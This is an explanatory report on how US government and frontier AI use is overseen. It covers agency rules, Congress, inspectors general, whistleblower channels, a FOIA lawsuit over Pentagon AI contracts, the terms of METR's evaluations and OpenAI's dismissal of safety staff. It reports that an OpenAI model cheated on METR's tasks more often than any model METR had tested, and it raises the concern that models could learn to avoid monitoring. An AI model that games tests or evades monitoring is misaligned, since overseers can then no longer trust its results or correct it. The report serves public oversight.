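Federal agencies have separate rules for their own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told them to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and keep people in charge of important decisions. Most agencies must also publish an annual list of their AI uses. But the testing rules do not cover AI in national security systems, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish a list.

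In US law, a national security system is one that handles classified information or that agencies use for intelligence, military command, weapons or similarly critical missions. Unclassified systems for routine work such as payroll do not count. The ordinary rules therefore cover the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's use of Claude, and possibly some office work on GenAI.mil, but not classified deployments.

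In October 2024 President Biden tried to fill this gap with a national security memorandum and an accompanying framework. The framework banned some uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required testing and human oversight for other high-impact uses, though officials could waive some of the requirements. A Brennan Center report on the business of military AI called the Biden-era rules inadequate from the start and warned that the Trump administration might weaken them further.

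President Trump's June 2026 memorandum now covers many of the same subjects as the 2024 framework, and it is uncertain how far the framework still binds anyone. Under either document, agencies mainly supervise themselves, and an outsider who suspects that an agency skipped a test has no right to see the results.

### What Congress and inspectors general can demand

Members of Congress can see classified information without a security clearance, though their staff need one. The law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and the armed services committees oversee the Pentagon. Committees can subpoena officials, companies and documents, and Congress can withhold money until an agency answers. The committees could ask how often Claude Gov refuses requests, whether anyone reads its risk scores, or what the government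 blacked out in OpenAI's contract.

Committee majorities control subpoenas. Individual members can write letters, as several did in 2026 about the unpublished framework for reviewing models, but officials can ignore the letters. Officials might have answered some of the members' questions in a private briefing, which the public would not necessarily know about.

In June, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) described Congress as "missing in action". It argued that only Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and possibly license them. A statute could also make the rules for choosing trusted partners more transparent. According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the June executive order lets a few developers and officials write those rules largely outside legislative or ordinary regulatory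 procedures.

Members of Congress have since introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress called early attempts to deal with these problems. The think tank wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

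Congress has passed more modest measures. The defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and to develop a department-wide method for doing so by June 2027. A shared method could eventually give committees comparable results for different suppliers, but many of the models now in use may be obsolete by then.

Inspectors general audit and investigate their own agencies and report to both the agency head and Congress. They can see most agency records and subpoena documents from contractors. The Pentagon's inspector general could compare OpenAI's contract with the logs of what officials asked the model to do, which no journalist or state regulator can do. The defence secretary can block an inquiry involving operational plans or intelligence, but the inspector general must then tell Congress.

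Inspectors general have limited independence. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. No inspector general is publicly known to have audited Claude or ChatGPT on a classified network.

### Reporting a problem that is secret

Staff who notice a model misbehaving on a classified network must report it through approved channels. Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not forward the complaint, the employee can approach the committees directly, after giving notice and getting instructions on how to protect classified information.

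An "urgent concern" can be any serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity, so it could include a model that slants its reports. But one analyst may see too few misleading summaries to notice a pattern. Employees of Pentagon contractors have separate protections when they report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a danger to public safety, though different rules apply to intelligence work.

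According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 protects AI developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

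A state law cannot authorise anyone to give classified information to California's attorney general. An OpenAI engineer with a security clearance would still have to report a problem involving such information through federal channels, even if it came from a decision the company made in training.

### The lawsuit for the Pentagon's AI contracts

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask federal agencies for records and sue if an agency refuses. Agencies can withhold classified material and confidential business information, and the act does not cover records that only a company holds. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts in April 2026, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. By September, it had obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

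The papers contain some details that were not in the companies' announcements. Under the February version of OpenAI's contract, company engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. All four developers agreed to send engineers and policy experts to exercises to work through imagined scenarios with the Pentagon. These exercises could help developers understand how the military uses their models, though nothing in the papers indicates that outside safety researchers attend.

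The lawsuit has not settled what OpenAI agreed to about refusals. The disputed document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI's classified deployment contract of 27 February also has a section headed "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government redacted all the text under the heading, according to Biddle. That section could contain the same definition or a new one.

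The government's lawyer later said the disputed document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. The Intercept is not a neutral observer, since it has a separate copyright lawsuit against the company, but anyone could settle this dispute by reading the final contract. No court ruling on the redactions appears to be public, and a judge could still examine the hidden text privately.

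### What outside evaluators may publish

Evaluators who work with a developer's permission can see material that no records request would reach. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without safeguards to test, along with access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR published its findings on 26 June 2026, the day the limited preview began, so companies in the preview could read an outside assessment from the start.

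The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR estimated that the model could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or over 270 hours if it counted as success. The second figure is far beyond what the tests could measure reliably. This information would have helped a partner decide how much unsupervised work to give the model.

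METR (2026) did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Both organisations understood informally that the review would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had published its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, on the same terms.

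METR loosened these terms in a pilot study of risks at several AI companies, which did not have to approve the whole report. Each company could still redact its private information. Until it approved any of that information for publication, it could also withdraw without an announcement, so readers might never have known if the riskiest company had dropped out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

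OpenAI gave outside researchers much deeper access after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

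OpenAI could redact any private information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. METR negotiated a notice at the top of the report stating that OpenAI had made no redactions important to the conclusions beyond those noted in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

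Wijk and colleagues also admitted that they worried a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting researchers in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, and their openness makes the report more credible. Most work of this kind involves the same conflict, but a regulator with the power to demand transcripts would not face this pressure.

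None of this gave the researchers access to customers' use of a model. METR argues that if future models show fewer bad tendencies, evaluators will need deep access to internal systems to find out whether those models have simply learned to avoid monitoring. On a classified network, some of the systems they would need to examine belong to the agency, so evaluators would need its permission and their own clearances. They would then have to follow secrecy rules much stricter than a company's.

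### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who can answer their questions. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

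Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI had told him in person, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, said that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still working out its internal policies as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood.

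Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. According to the letter, this work was coordinated with board members and senior executives, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

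All three denied leaking information to the press about whether OpenAI's newest models were harder to monitor. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or reduce outside evaluators' access.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what each person shared and what the rules were at the time. The accounts of Korbak's case may conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI could have dismissed him over messages to METR and still regard the matter as a breach of confidentiality, unrelated to any safety concern he raised. The company may also have legal reasons not to discuss former employees publicly.

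Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever account is true. They also asked it to keep Sam Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees. California's new whistleblower protections would offer limited help to staff who speak to METR, because the act does not list outside evaluators among the people employees can safely report to.
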